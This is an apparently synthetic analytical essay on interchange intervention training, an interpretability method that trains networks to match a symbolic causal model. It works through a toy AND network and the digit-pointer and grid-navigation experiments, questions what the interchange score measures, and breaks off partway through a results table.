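# Does interchange intervention training instil the intended structure? The evidence from generalization, distillation and explanation

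## How interchange intervention training works and how it is scored

Interchange intervention training (IIT) trains a neural network to solve a task in the way specified by a small symbolic program, which the experimenter writes beforehand. The network is trained both to answer correctly and to respond to interchange interventions as the program would. In these interventions, an internal state computed for one input replaces the matching state while the network processes another. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on tasks involving handwritten digits, navigation in a grid world and inference between sentences.

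Ordinary training doesn't constrain how a network reaches its answers. A network that gets every training example right may have learned the general solution, or it may have learned a set of special cases that fails on unfamiliar combinations. People often know a lot about how a task should be solved, such as that the colour word and the size word in a command pick out an object independently of each other. Interchange intervention training (IIT) tries to build such knowledge into a network that still learns from data. Its developers report better generalization to new combinations, and a Stanford AI Lab blog post also describes using it to compress language models and to explain a text classifier's decisions by concepts. These gains are fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to show that they come from the intended structure. Showing this depends on what the training requires and what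 the usual score measures.

### Causal models, alignments and swaps

The symbolic program is a causal model, which consists of a set of variables. Each variable has a range of possible values, a set of parent variables, and a rule that computes its value from theirs. Variables without parents are inputs, those without children are outputs, and the rest are intermediate variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which a causal model could add three numbers x, y and z by first computing S = x + y, carrying z along unchanged, and then adding z to S. A neural network fits the same definition, with its neurons as variables and its weights and activation functions as the rules, so one can perform the same operations on both.

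Comparing the causal model with the network requires an alignment, which assigns each variable of the model to a set of neurons. For the adding network, an alignment might assign S, the sum of the first two numbers, to a particular hidden vector. This assignment is a hypothesis, since a network that adds perfectly may store the sum elsewhere or never compute it.

The test is an interchange intervention, or swap for short. It takes two inputs. The base input b is the one that the model processes, and the source input s supplies the state to paste in. For any model M and set of variables V,

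$$\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V) = \text{the output of } M \text{ on } b \text{, with } V \text{ set to the value it takes on } s.$$

The causal model outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's value of S, 1 + 2, with the source's, 4 + 5, changes the base output to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12 after the matching swap of hidden vectors, that is one piece of evidence for the alignment. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call the causal model an abstraction of the network only if the two agree on every pair of inputs, for every intermediate variable.

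It would be simpler to train a small classifier (a probe) to read S from the hidden vector, but this wouldn't show that the network uses S, because a network can hold information that it never uses. The same paper constructs an adding network with three hidden neurons. The first holds x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third z. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe finds x + y in the first neuron and z in the third, as the hypothesis predicts, but neither neuron affects the answer. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for such interventions, reports a similar result in the language model Pythia-6.9B. It tested where the model represents the gender of a name in sentences like "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position, but swaps in a trained one-dimensional direction changed the pronoun at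 far fewer places.

### The training loss and the score

Researchers first used swaps to analyse networks that were already trained. They had to search for an alignment among an enormous number of candidates, because any subset of neurons could in principle carry a variable. In IIT, the experimenter instead picks the alignment first and trains the network until it fits.

One training step goes as follows. The experimenter draws a base input and a source input. The causal model runs on the source to obtain the value of V, then on the base with V fixed at that value, and its output becomes the label. The network runs on the source, and the software stores the activations of the neurons aligned with V. Then it runs on the base, and the stored activations overwrite the ones that would have arisen there. The loss compares the network's output with the label. Written over all pairs, for a causal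 model C, a network N with parameters θ, and an alignment Π,

$$L_{\text{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(C, b, s, V),\ \text{IntInv}(N^{\theta}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big).$$

When there are several intermediate variables, each has its own such sum. The experimenter adds this loss to the ordinary task loss. Geiger and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1 in their experiment on sentence pairs. A variant called the typed intervention also swaps between the sites of two different variables that have the same range of values.

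The overwriting does not cut the activations off from the computation that produced them, so the gradient of the loss can flow back through them. Suppose the swap happens in a hidden layer h, and split that layer into the aligned neurons h_A and the rest, h_R. After the swap, the layers above receive h_A(s) and h_R(b). For the parameters θ′ of the layers below, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial \theta'} = \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial h_A}\,\frac{\partial h_A(s)}{\partial \theta'} + \frac{\partial \text{Loss}}{\partial h_R}\,\frac{\partial h_R(b)}{\partial \theta'}.$$

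Above the swap, the weights are updated as in any other training step. Below it, the same weights receive two gradient contributions, one from processing the source and one from processing the base. The Stanford blog post calls the resulting graphs "Frankenstein" graphs, since they are stitched together from two examples. The source contribution pushes the aligned neurons to encode the source's value of V in a form that the upper layers can use. The base contribution acts on the other neurons in the layer. If those neurons also carry the base's value of V and the upper layers rely on it, the answer after the swap will be wrong, and the gradient will reduce that reliance. The base contribution is the reason to expect IIT to concentrate a variable in its assigned place, though it has an effect only where the stray information affects the output.

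The score uses the same comparison with matches in place of losses. Let κ be the map that turns the network's raw output into an answer, usually by picking the class with the highest value, and let n be the number of possible inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IntInv}(C, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\text{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\big],$$

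which is the share of matched swaps after which network and causal model give the same answer. When base and source are the same input the swap changes nothing, so on those pairs the score is just ordinary accuracy. It remains the usual measure in this field. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that analyse the internals of language models, scores the localization of causal variables by the same proportion.

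### A worked example: Boolean AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes Boolean AND and is small enough to check by hand. The causal model copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into V₂, and outputs V₁ AND V₂. The network codes True as 1 and False as 0, and has two linear hidden neurons, H₁ with weights [0.45, 0.05] and H₂ with weights [0.05, 0.5]. Its output is H₁ + H₂ − 1, and a value above zero means True. The alignment assigns V₁ to H₁ and V₂ to H₂.

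| Input | H₁ | H₂ | Output (H₁ + H₂ − 1) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (F, F) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | False |

All four answers are correct. There are no other inputs, so no behavioural test could find fault with this network.

Now for the swaps. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables, which makes 32 matched swaps. Since H₁ and H₂ are the whole hidden layer, each swap amounts to taking H₁ from one input and H₂ from another, and each of the 16 possible combinations occurs twice, once as a swap of H₁ and once as a swap of H₂. The causal model answers True when the input behind H₁ has a True in first place and the input behind H₂ has a True in second place. Four combinations meet that condition:

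| H₁ from | H₂ from | H₁ + H₂ at the start | Output at the start | Output after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | (T, T) | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| (T, T) | (F, T) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (T, F) | (T, T) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| (T, F) | (F, T) | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.13 |

All four rows should give True, but at the start only the first does. The sum in each of the two middle rows is exactly 1.00, so the output is zero, which counts as False. The sum in the last row is too low, at 0.95. The other twelve combinations correctly give False because their sums never exceed 0.60. Each of the three failing combinations occurs twice, so 6 of the 32 swaps fail and the interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

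The small cross-weights cause this. On the input (T, T), each neuron gets an extra 0.05 from the other neuron's input, and without those two contributions the sum would be 0.95. The network reaches the right answer only because H₁ carries a little of V₂ and H₂ carries a little of V₁. A swap that removes one or both contributions reveals this dependence.

One IIT update raises the score to 32 matches out of 32 swaps, and the four ordinary answers are still correct. The new weights are [0.5012, 0.05] for H₁ and [0.05, 0.5512] for H₂, with a bias of −0.9488 and output weights of 1.0231 and 1.0256. A single gradient step of size 0.1 on the logistic loss, for the combination in the last row of the table, reproduces these figures. The output there is −0.05, which gives True a probability of about 0.49, and the target is 1. Multiplying the error of about 0.51 by 0.1 gives a step of 0.051, which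 is added to the bias and to each hidden weight whose input was 1. As the table's last column shows, all four combinations now give True. The highest output among the twelve others is −0.28, so they remain False.

The update, however, leaves the cross-weights at 0.05. In the pair used for the update, H₁ came from (T, F), where the second input is 0, and a weight on an input of 0 receives no gradient. The same holds for H₂ and the first input. If the update had used the second row of the table instead, where H₁ comes from (T, T), the cross-weight in H₁ would have doubled to 0.10. Other pairs push it down, so longer training on all of them need not have that effect, but no term in the loss specifically penalizes the leak. After the update, H₁ takes the values 0, 0.05, 0.5012 and 0.5512 on the four inputs, so H₁ alone reveals both inputs. The leak moves the output by about 0.05, and the smallest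 margin is 0.13, so it never changes an answer. A network can therefore score perfectly even if its neurons carry more than their own variables, as long as the extra information doesn't change the outcome of any swap tested.

In the same example, a network with none of the intended structure could score 75%. If a third neuron, outside the alignment, computed AND by itself, and H₁ and H₂ had no connection to the output, every swap would leave the network's answer as it was for the base input. The causal model's answer also stays the same in 24 of the 32 swaps, because replacing V₁ matters only when V₂ is True and the new value differs from the old, and likewise for V₂. The starting network, at 81.25%, matches the causal model on just two more swaps than this. The score a network can get without the intended structure differs from task to task, and a high percentage may mean little where most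 swaps should not change the answer.

### The zero-loss theorem and what it leaves open

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the IIT loss summed over all pairs of inputs is zero, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. They assume that the loss function is never negative, and that it is zero only when the network's answer, after the map κ is applied, equals the causal model's.

The proof uses the fact that a sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. By the assumption on the loss function, a zero term means that the network and the causal model give the same answer for that base and source. If the sum is zero, they therefore agree for every pair, which is how the paper defines causal abstraction for a single intermediate variable. The converse is false, because after its update the AND network satisfies the definition but still has a loss of about 0.63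 on the repaired combination, down from about 0.72.

The theorem is correct but close to a restatement of the definition. How much we can conclude from it about a real network depends on whether its premise holds and how strict the definition is.

The premise does not hold in practice, because the experiments use cross-entropy, which stays above zero for any finite output. Geiger and colleagues say that they do not expect a loss of zero in general. They suggest treating the accuracy as a matter of degree: the higher it is, the more justified one is in reasoning about the causal model in place of the network. That seems reasonable if the failures are spread evenly, but they may not be. In the starting AND network, all six failures fall among the eight swaps whose correct answer is True, so accuracy is 25% for True and 100% for False, or 81.25% overall. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) makes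 a general case against the single global score for this reason, and proposes looking for the subsets of inputs on which a causal model fits the network exactly.

On tasks of realistic size, no one sums over all pairs either. Geiger and colleagues used a set of sentence pairs with 500,000 training examples, which give 250 billion ordered pairs of base and source. They trained on one million of these, or four in every million. For each base they drew 20 sources and tried to ensure that 10 of them would change the correct label, so that most of the training would not go to swaps that leave the label unchanged. They also report that how they formed pairs affected performance on the navigation task, and they left the matter for later research. The trained network and its measured score can therefore both depend on how pairs are sampled, which the formulas don't specify.

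The definition has gaps that would remain even at zero loss over all pairs. It treats one intermediate variable at a time and marginalises out the others, which means removing them from the causal model and connecting their parents directly to their children. A network may pass each of these separate tests and still fail when two variables change together. In an artificial example, a network keeps a spare copy of the input outside the alignment and gives a wrong answer whenever both aligned sites disagree with that copy. A double swap triggers the fault, but ordinary inputs and single swaps never do. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) accordingly defines the swap for several sources at once. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count the cases in a complete test of a toy problem, where the task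 is to say whether two pairs of shapes are of the same kind (both equal or both unequal). With three shapes there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate variable involves 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both involves 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The AND network escapes this problem only because its two aligned neurons make up the whole hidden layer, so any state produced by a double swap can also be produced by a single swap.

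Another gap is that interchange intervention accuracy checks only the output variables. The full relation in the paper by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues requires every variable of the causal model to take the right value after an intervention, including the intermediate ones downstream of the swap. If variable A feeds variable B and B feeds the answer, one can swap A and observe the right answer without learning whether the neurons assigned to B played any part. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that the score does not use the causal model's variables, mechanisms or graph. Their method looks for an alignment in a network with fixed weights, using a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce instead of an executable causal model. On the *MIB* tasks it performed on par with the standard supervised method, given the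 same amount of data and training. If a method can do as well without anyone writing down the algorithm, then a good score is weak evidence for that algorithm over a rival that predicts the same answers under the same swaps.

Swaps also paste in only values that some real input produces. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) classes them as a special case of ordinary interventions, which could set a variable to any value. But the restriction applies to each pasted part separately, so the combined state may be one that no input produces, as with H₁ = 0.45 and H₂ = 0.50 in the AND network.

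### Comparison methods and the checks that a result should pass

An IIT-trained network gets more supervision than one trained in the ordinary way, because the causal model supplies correct answers for millions of artificial situations. That extra supervision probably has some effect regardless of the swaps. To test whether the swaps themselves matter, Geiger and colleagues compare IIT with two methods that use the same causal model in other ways.

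The multi-task objective trains a small linear classifier to read the value of each variable from the neurons aligned with it, and lets the gradient change the network as well as the classifier. For a classifier P with its own parameters φ, the added loss is

$$\sum_{x} \text{Loss}\big(P^{\varphi}(\Pi(V) \text{ on input } x),\ V \text{ on input } x\big).$$

This probe also changes the network it is applied to. It makes the variable readable at the chosen site, but the rest of the network may or may not use it there.

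Data augmentation changes only the network's inputs. The experimenter moves part of one training example into another and uses the causal model to label the result. This recombination can follow the same causal structure as an interchange intervention and add the same number of labels, but the network still processes each complete input from start to finish.

The three methods can give different results on the AND network. Augmentation can only generate the four inputs, which the starting network already classifies correctly. A classifier can read V₁ from H₁ with a threshold at 0.25, and the same threshold works for V₂ and H₂, so the multi-task classifiers could also be perfect from the start. In that case, neither method would reveal an error, while IIT would still reveal six. Experiments are needed to show whether this difference matters outside a toy problem, and the answer may differ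 for behaviour and internal structure.

Five checks, taken together, go a long way towards deciding whether IIT has installed the structure it was meant to install.

1. Held-out behaviour. Does the network give correct answers on inputs unlike those in training, and in particular on new combinations of familiar parts? This is the benefit most often claimed for IIT. It says little about the inside of the network, since very different mechanisms can produce the same answers.

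2. Held-out interchange accuracy. Do the swaps still match the causal model when base and source come from data that the network has not seen? A high score on the training pairs may reflect nothing more than successful optimisation. The held-out score also has to be well above what a network would get if the swaps had no effect on it.

3. A control with the same extra labels and no internal swaps. Data augmentation is the natural candidate, provided that it receives as many labelled examples as IIT and covers the same combinations. If it does equally well on new inputs, the gain in behaviour comes from the causal model's labels, and the swaps have earned no credit for it.

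4. The effect of unaligned components. The IIT loss asks the aligned neurons to carry their variable, but it contains no term that requires the rest of the network to stay out of the way. One can test this by resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, to see whether the output depends on it. If components that the intended structure treats as irrelevant turn out to matter, the network is doing something that the causal model leaves out. A later variant, strict IIT, adds a loss against such effects.

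5. Sensitivity to the chosen alignment. Geiger and colleagues report that the choice of site substantially affected both performance and generalization in the navigation task, and that in the digit task alignments near the output layer were ineffective. A result from one favourable site, found after several attempts, is weaker than one that holds across a range of plausible sites. The opposite pattern is also informative: if a deliberately mismatched alignment brought the same improvement, the intended structure could hardly be its cause.

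## Pointer-value retrieval: interchange training against data augmentation

IIT's largest reported gain is on a puzzle with four handwritten digits, in which one digit determines which of the other three is the answer. After ordinary training, a network gets none of the held-out test images right, while a network of the same design trained with IIT gets about 94% right. Data augmentation, which uses the same causal model but swaps nothing inside the network, reaches about 91%, so most of the improvement doesn't require internal swaps.

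### The task and its held-out digits

Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, designed a family of tasks in which the value at one place in the input determines where the answer is. The version that IIT's developers used, MNIST-PVR, arranges four images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit is the pointer. If it is 0 to 3, the answer is the top-right digit; if it is 4 to 6, the bottom-left digit; and if it is 7 to 9, the bottom-right digit.

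When every digit can appear anywhere, this is easy. Zhang and colleagues trained two common image-recognition networks, VGG and ResNet, and both reached 100% on new images. The hard version withholds certain digits from certain positions:

| Position | Digits in training | Digits in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Top left (pointer) | all | all |
| Top right | 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Bottom left | 0, 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 |
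| Bottom right | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 7, 8, 9 |

Of the 10,000 possible arrangements of four digits, 2,940 can occur in training and 360 in the test. Every digit and every pointer value still appears in training, so a network that had learned to read digits and follow the pointer would do well on the test.

Both networks fitted the training images perfectly but did worse than random guessing on the test. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the scores a network gave each possible answer on test images with pointer 0. The right answer on these images is always 1, 2 or 3. No training image with pointer 0 has any of those answers, because 1, 2 and 3 never appear at top right in training. The network had learned this regularity and gave all three answers very low scores.

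So the failure doesn't necessarily mean that these networks can't learn pointer rules. Withholding the digits creates a pattern that always holds in training and never in the test. In another version of the task, the network had to add several numbers from a sequence, and Zhang and colleagues withheld certain runs of numbers. This ruled out no answers, because other runs have the same sums, and the networks that trained successfully got 100% of the withheld cases right. On MNIST-PVR, a network needs some evidence that pointer 0 can go with answer 1, and the training methods differ in whether they provide it.

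### The causal model and the place of the swap

The causal model has four intermediate variables, one for the label of each digit image. It takes digit recognition as given and specifies only the pointer rule:

$$O = \begin{cases} Y_{\text{TR}} & \text{if } Y_{\text{TL}} \in \{0,1,2,3\} \\ Y_{\text{BL}} & \text{if } Y_{\text{TL}} \in \{4,5,6\} \\ Y_{\text{BR}} & \text{if } Y_{\text{TL}} \in \{7,8,9\} \end{cases}$$

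where TL, TR, BL and BR stand for top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right.

Geiger and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with Zhang and colleagues' settings. For the alignment, they chose the layer after the first max-pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping the highest value in each small neighbourhood. They divided this layer into quadrants and assigned each one to the digit directly beneath it. No other arrangement worked in early trials.

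The chosen layer comes very early in the network, after a single convolution. In a standard ResNet18, each position in this layer depends on a patch of 11 × 11 pixels. An MNIST digit image is 28 pixels wide, so no position can contain information about a whole digit. A quadrant of this layer holds something like a filtered copy of the handwriting, and the later layers still have to identify the digit.

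### A typed swap, step by step

Typed interventions can also swap between the sites of two different variables. They suit this task well because all four variables take digits from 0 to 9 as values and the four quadrants have the same shape, so any quadrant can replace any other.

Take the following two images, both of which can occur in training:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Answer |
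|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Source | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 4 |

A typed swap from the source's top left to the base's top right goes as follows.

1. The causal model runs on the source and finds that the top-left label is 1.
2. It then runs on the base with the top-right label set to 1. The pointer is still 0, so the answer is the top-right label, and the target for training is 1.
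3. The network processes the source as far as the first max-pooling, and the software stores the top-left quadrant.
4. The network processes the base to the same layer. The stored activations overwrite the top-right quadrant, and the other three quadrants stay as they were.
5. The remaining layers compute an answer, and the loss compares it with 1.

The network has now received a training signal for pointer 0 with answer 1, a pairing that no training image contains. An ordinary swap at top right would instead have brought in the source's 4, pairing pointer 0 with answer 4, which many training images already contain.

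The typed objective covers all 16 pairings of a source quadrant with a target quadrant, including the four that leave the digit in its own position. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, later used typed swaps to teach language models which letters their tokens contain. They explain that swaps within a single variable teach a model the content together with its position, while typed swaps can produce representations that don't depend on position. They say the digit experiment achieved this for handwritten images.

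### The results

Geiger and colleagues compared six ways of training the same network. The figures are percentages, and "held-out" refers to the test with the withheld digits.

| Training | Behaviour, training | Behaviour, held-out | Interchange, training | Interchange, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10 | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 99.64 | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| IIT | 99.60 | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
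| IIT + multi-task | 99.60 | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| Data augmentation | 99.40 | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT without typing | 99.41 | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

The multi-task objective, which here used one classifier per quadrant, had no effect on held-out behaviour on its own. For data augmentation, Geiger and colleagues cut a random quadrant from one training image and pasted it over a random quadrant of another.

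The row for IIT without typing is perhaps the most informative. This method uses the same causal model, alignment and kind of loss as the successful version with typing, and it has the highest interchange intervention accuracy on training data of the six. Yet it gets fewer than one in a thousand of the held-out images right. Geiger and colleagues conclude that typing is crucial for generalization, which is clearly true on this task.

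### Typed swaps supply the missing combinations

The most likely explanation is that typed swaps, like augmentation, expose the network to pairings of pointer and answer that the training images lack, whereas the other methods in the table do not. This is an inference from the design of the task, and Geiger and colleagues don't make it.

Zhang and colleagues drew the digit for each position independently. An ordinary swap, such as replacing a base's top-right digit with a source's, therefore produces an arrangement that could have come up in training, and it comes up with the same frequency. These swaps amount to more training data from the same restricted set, and because they all obey the false regularity, they can't contradict it.

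Typed swaps do contradict it. If all digits are equally common and all 16 pairings of quadrants are equally likely, about 8% of typed swaps on training data require an answer that never occurs with that pointer in the training images. That should be enough to teach the network that these combinations of pointer and answer exist.

Typed IIT resembles augmentation even more closely because the swap happens so early in the network. With digit blocks of 40 × 40 pixels, the size that Zhang and colleagues used, each quadrant of the layer depends almost entirely on the block beneath it. Only positions along the inner borders also take in pixels from a neighbouring block, and those pixels are nearly always blank margin. The network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a 1 produces the same activations at top left as at top right. Replacing the top-right quadrant with the source's top-left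 one should therefore put the layer in almost the same state as pasting the image of the 1 into the base picture. Small differences remain at the edges and from normalization over the training batch, but the later layers receive nearly the same input, with the same label, in both cases.

The network's architecture already guarantees the position-independent representations that Huang and colleagues mention, at least at this layer. Typed training can still change how the later layers use a digit that appears in an unfamiliar position.

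In IIT's defence, the method uses no held-out images. The 1 in the example comes from a training image where it was in a permitted position, and the label comes from the causal model alone. The experimenter knows that a digit is the same digit in any position, and IIT is meant to pass on this kind of knowledge. The test is also harder than the swaps. Each swap introduces at most one withheld digit, while every test image has three, in handwriting the network has never processed. Reaching 94% accuracy under those conditions is real generalization.

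I think this reply succeeds as a defence of using the causal model.

It gives less support to the internal swaps, because all of it applies equally to augmentation. Augmentation also takes its labels from the causal model, uses no held-out images and introduces one withheld digit at a time.

### What the interchange score measures on this task

Geiger and colleagues take the held-out interchange score of 96.64% to mean that the causal model is a near-perfect abstraction of their best network. But if swapping activations at this layer is almost the same as pasting in an image, the score is almost the same as ordinary accuracy on pasted images and should be predictable from behaviour alone.

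Suppose that the scored swaps are typed, with all 16 pairings equally likely. On held-out images, about one swap in six then requires an answer that did occur with that pointer in training. Moving a 5 from bottom left to top right under pointer 0 is an example. The other five in six require a withheld pairing. If a network handles familiar pairings as well as it handles training images, and withheld pairings as well as it handles test images, then

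$$\text{predicted score} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{training accuracy}) + \tfrac{5}{6}\,(\text{held-out accuracy}).$$

| Training | Predicted from behaviour | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.5 | 20.60 |
| Multi-task | 16.6 | 20.50 |
| IIT | 94.9 | 94.85 |
| IIT + multi-task | 96.6 | 96.64 |
| Data augmentation | 92.3 | 92.00 |
| IIT without typing | 16.6 | 16.88 |

Four of the six predictions are within about a third of a point of the reported score, and the other two are about four points too low. The formula makes these predictions without any information about the network's internals, so on this task the held-out interchange score adds very little to the behavioural result. A network that fails the held-out test completely scores 17% to 20%.

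Geiger and colleagues don't state whether the swaps they scored were typed, so the calculation rests on an assumption, but the close fit suggests that the held-out ones were. On training data, a network that fails on withheld pairings would score at most about 92% on typed swaps, so the 99.47% for IIT without typing presumably comes from swaps within the same position. The 92% ceiling also accounts for most of the standard network's shortfall on training data, where it scores 88.80%. Geiger and colleagues attribute that fairly high score to convolutions, which keep information from different parts of the image apart. That seems right, and it means the network already kept the quadrants separate before any interchange training.

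The alignment leaves little room for a hidden bypass at this layer, because the four quadrants make up the whole layer and ResNet18's shortcut connections begin only after it. The concern about unaligned components, which *InterpBench* (2024) also raises, therefore doesn't arise where the swap is made. However, the experiment tests very little of the network's later processing. In the causal model, the pointer selects one of three labels, but all of that selection happens in layers where no swaps are made, so a network could implement it in many different ways and get the same score.

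### The three-point lead over augmentation

IIT scores 93.93% on held-out behaviour and augmentation scores 90.90%, so IIT makes about a third fewer errors. That would be a worthwhile improvement if it were reliable, but Geiger and colleagues report no spread across training runs for this task, although they used three random seeds for the navigation task. Runs can differ a good deal on problems of this kind. On harder, sequence-based versions of the task, Zhang and colleagues found that some runs learned quickly and generalized, while others fitted the training data slowly and then failed on new examples.

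Geiger and colleagues say the figure for augmentation is lower because augmentation reduces the mismatch between training and test data but leaves the training data skewed. Single typed swaps leave the data skewed in much the same way, so the skew can't easily account for the gap. The two methods may have differed in the number of recombined examples or the weight of the extra loss. Geiger and colleagues report neither for this task, so the control for extra labels is incomplete.

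Swapping hidden states may also help for reasons unrelated to causal structure. *PatchUp* (Faramarzi, Amini and colleagues, 2020) used no causal model and aimed only to reduce overfitting. It exchanged random blocks of hidden features between two images during training and mixed the labels in proportion. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, an 18-layer ResNet trained this way had an error rate of 19.1%, against 22.2% with CutMix, which pastes patches between the input images. The advantage is the same size as IIT's lead over augmentation. The comparison is loose, because PatchUp chooses a random layer at each step and mixes labels, and an earlier attempt to apply CutMix directly to hidden features worked less well than pasting at the input. Still, a three-point lead for hidden swaps over pasted images does not by itself show that the network has acquired a particular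 causal structure.

The best result, 96.01%, comes from combining IIT with the multi-task objective and is about two points higher than IIT alone. Geiger and colleagues don't report combining augmentation with the multi-task objective, so we can't tell whether the classifiers help IIT in particular or would help any method that supplies the missing pairings.

A direct test would train models with both methods on the same recombinations, in the same numbers and with the same loss weights, over several random seeds. If the two methods are as similar as the architecture suggests, most of the lead should disappear. No published replication or reanalysis of the experiment appears to do this. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) uses a version of the task with binary inputs and part of the data withheld, but it studies how ordinary training generalizes and doesn't involve IIT.

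The choice of layer matters as much as the size of the lead. In a standard ResNet18, the patch of the image that can influence a single position grows from 11 × 11 pixels at the chosen layer to 43 × 43 after the first group of residual blocks and 99 × 99 after the second. The whole image is only 80 × 80 in Zhang and colleagues' layout. At those later layers the quadrants no longer keep the digits apart by default, so IIT would have to separate them itself. Success there would be much better evidence that the training can install a structure, and would also distinguish IIT from augmentation, because a swap would no longer resemble a pasted image. Geiger and colleagues report only that aligning layers closer to the output was ineffective. They give no figures and don't say how many layers they tried. IIT is therefore known to work only at a layer where the network's architecture already kept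 the digits mostly separate.

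## Grounded navigation: partial gains on four kinds of new combination

A second experiment by Geiger and colleagues is a harder test than the digit experiment, where the network's architecture already kept the four digits apart at the layer where the swaps took place. It is harder because it assigns variables to slices of vectors in which nothing keeps those variables apart beforehand. The network has to follow written commands in a small grid world, and the tests cover four kinds of new combination. Compared with standard training, IIT alone clearly helped with new colour phrases and new size phrases, but did almost nothing for targets in a new direction. The best network, which combined IIT with the multi-task classifiers, still failed most of the time on two of the four tests.

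### The task and the withheld cases

The task comes from *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021). The network receives a command, such as "walk to the small red square cautiously", and a six-by-six grid containing an agent and several objects. It must output a sequence of actions, such as walking, pushing and turning left, that carries out the command. The measure is exact match, which counts an answer only if the whole sequence is right.

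ReaSCAN revises gSCAN, a benchmark that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. One gSCAN test used the new phrase "yellow square", but only 62.7% of its examples required both words to find the target. ReaSCAN adds objects that differ from the target in a single attribute, so a network that ignores a word will often go to the wrong place.

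Geiger and colleagues used only the simplest ReaSCAN commands, which have no relative clauses, and generated four tests:

| Test | Withheld from training | Seen in training | Training examples | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel colour | "yellow square" | "yellow circle", "red square" | 76,102 | 7,195 |
| Novel size | "small cylinder", in any colour | "big cylinder", "small square" | 76,102 | 7,227 |
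| Novel direction | targets south-west of the agent | targets in all other directions | 34,343 | 8,282 |
| Novel length | sequences of more than 10 actions | sequences of up to 10 actions | 52,662 | 1,338 |

The colour and size tests are about finding the right object. "Small" is relative, so the same cylinder can be the small one in one grid and the big one in another. The direction and length tests are about getting to the object, and they use only "walk to" commands without adverbs.

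### The causal model and its places in the network

The causal model solves the task in four steps.

1. It reads the target's size, colour and shape from the command.
2. It finds the target and the agent in the grid.
3. It computes the horizontal and vertical distances between them, each from −5 to 5.
4. It turns the two distances into actions, in the manner that the command asks for.

The network is a CNN-LSTM. A convolutional network (CNN) encodes the grid, and an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item while updating an internal state, encodes the command. A second LSTM, the decoder, produces the actions one at a time, using attention at each step to weight the encoded words and grid cells by relevance.

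Geiger and colleagues assign five variables to parts of this network. They split the encoder's 75-dimensional state at the noun ("square", for example) into three slices of 25 dimensions, for size, colour and shape. In the decoder's first state, which has 100 dimensions, they assign 50 to the vertical distance and 50 to the horizontal distance. The positions of the target and agent have no dimensions of their own.

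Unlike the quadrants in the digit task, these slices can be bypassed. The decoder can still attend to the state at the original colour word after the colour slice is swapped, or to the grid, where the target hasn't moved, after a distance is swapped. IIT therefore has to train the network to rely on the slices over its other sources of information.

The description of the network is also incomplete. Geiger and colleagues say that it derives the distances from the command and the grid together. But in the gSCAN baseline it is based on, the decoder's first state depends only on the command, so it can't contain a distance in the grid. Their network would need a change to this part of the baseline, and they don't describe one.

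### The results

The figures below are percentages of exact matches on the held-out cases, averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets. The interchange scores also require the whole action sequence to match.

| Test | Measure | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT + multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Behaviour | 55.98 (6.31) | 76.91 (5.02) | 74.12 (6.00) | 80.37 (0.88) |
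| | Interchange | 44.26 (2.76) | 68.42 (0.20) | 70.63 (9.33) | 70.73 (6.86) |
| Size | Behaviour | 41.67 (6.24) | 39.46 (7.68) | 65.65 (4.26) | 74.84 (0.04) |
| | Interchange | 35.57 (2.64) | 45.83 (2.45) | 65.18 (2.84) | 75.34 (0.91) |
| Direction | Behaviour | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.26 (0.14) | 14.72 (3.54) |
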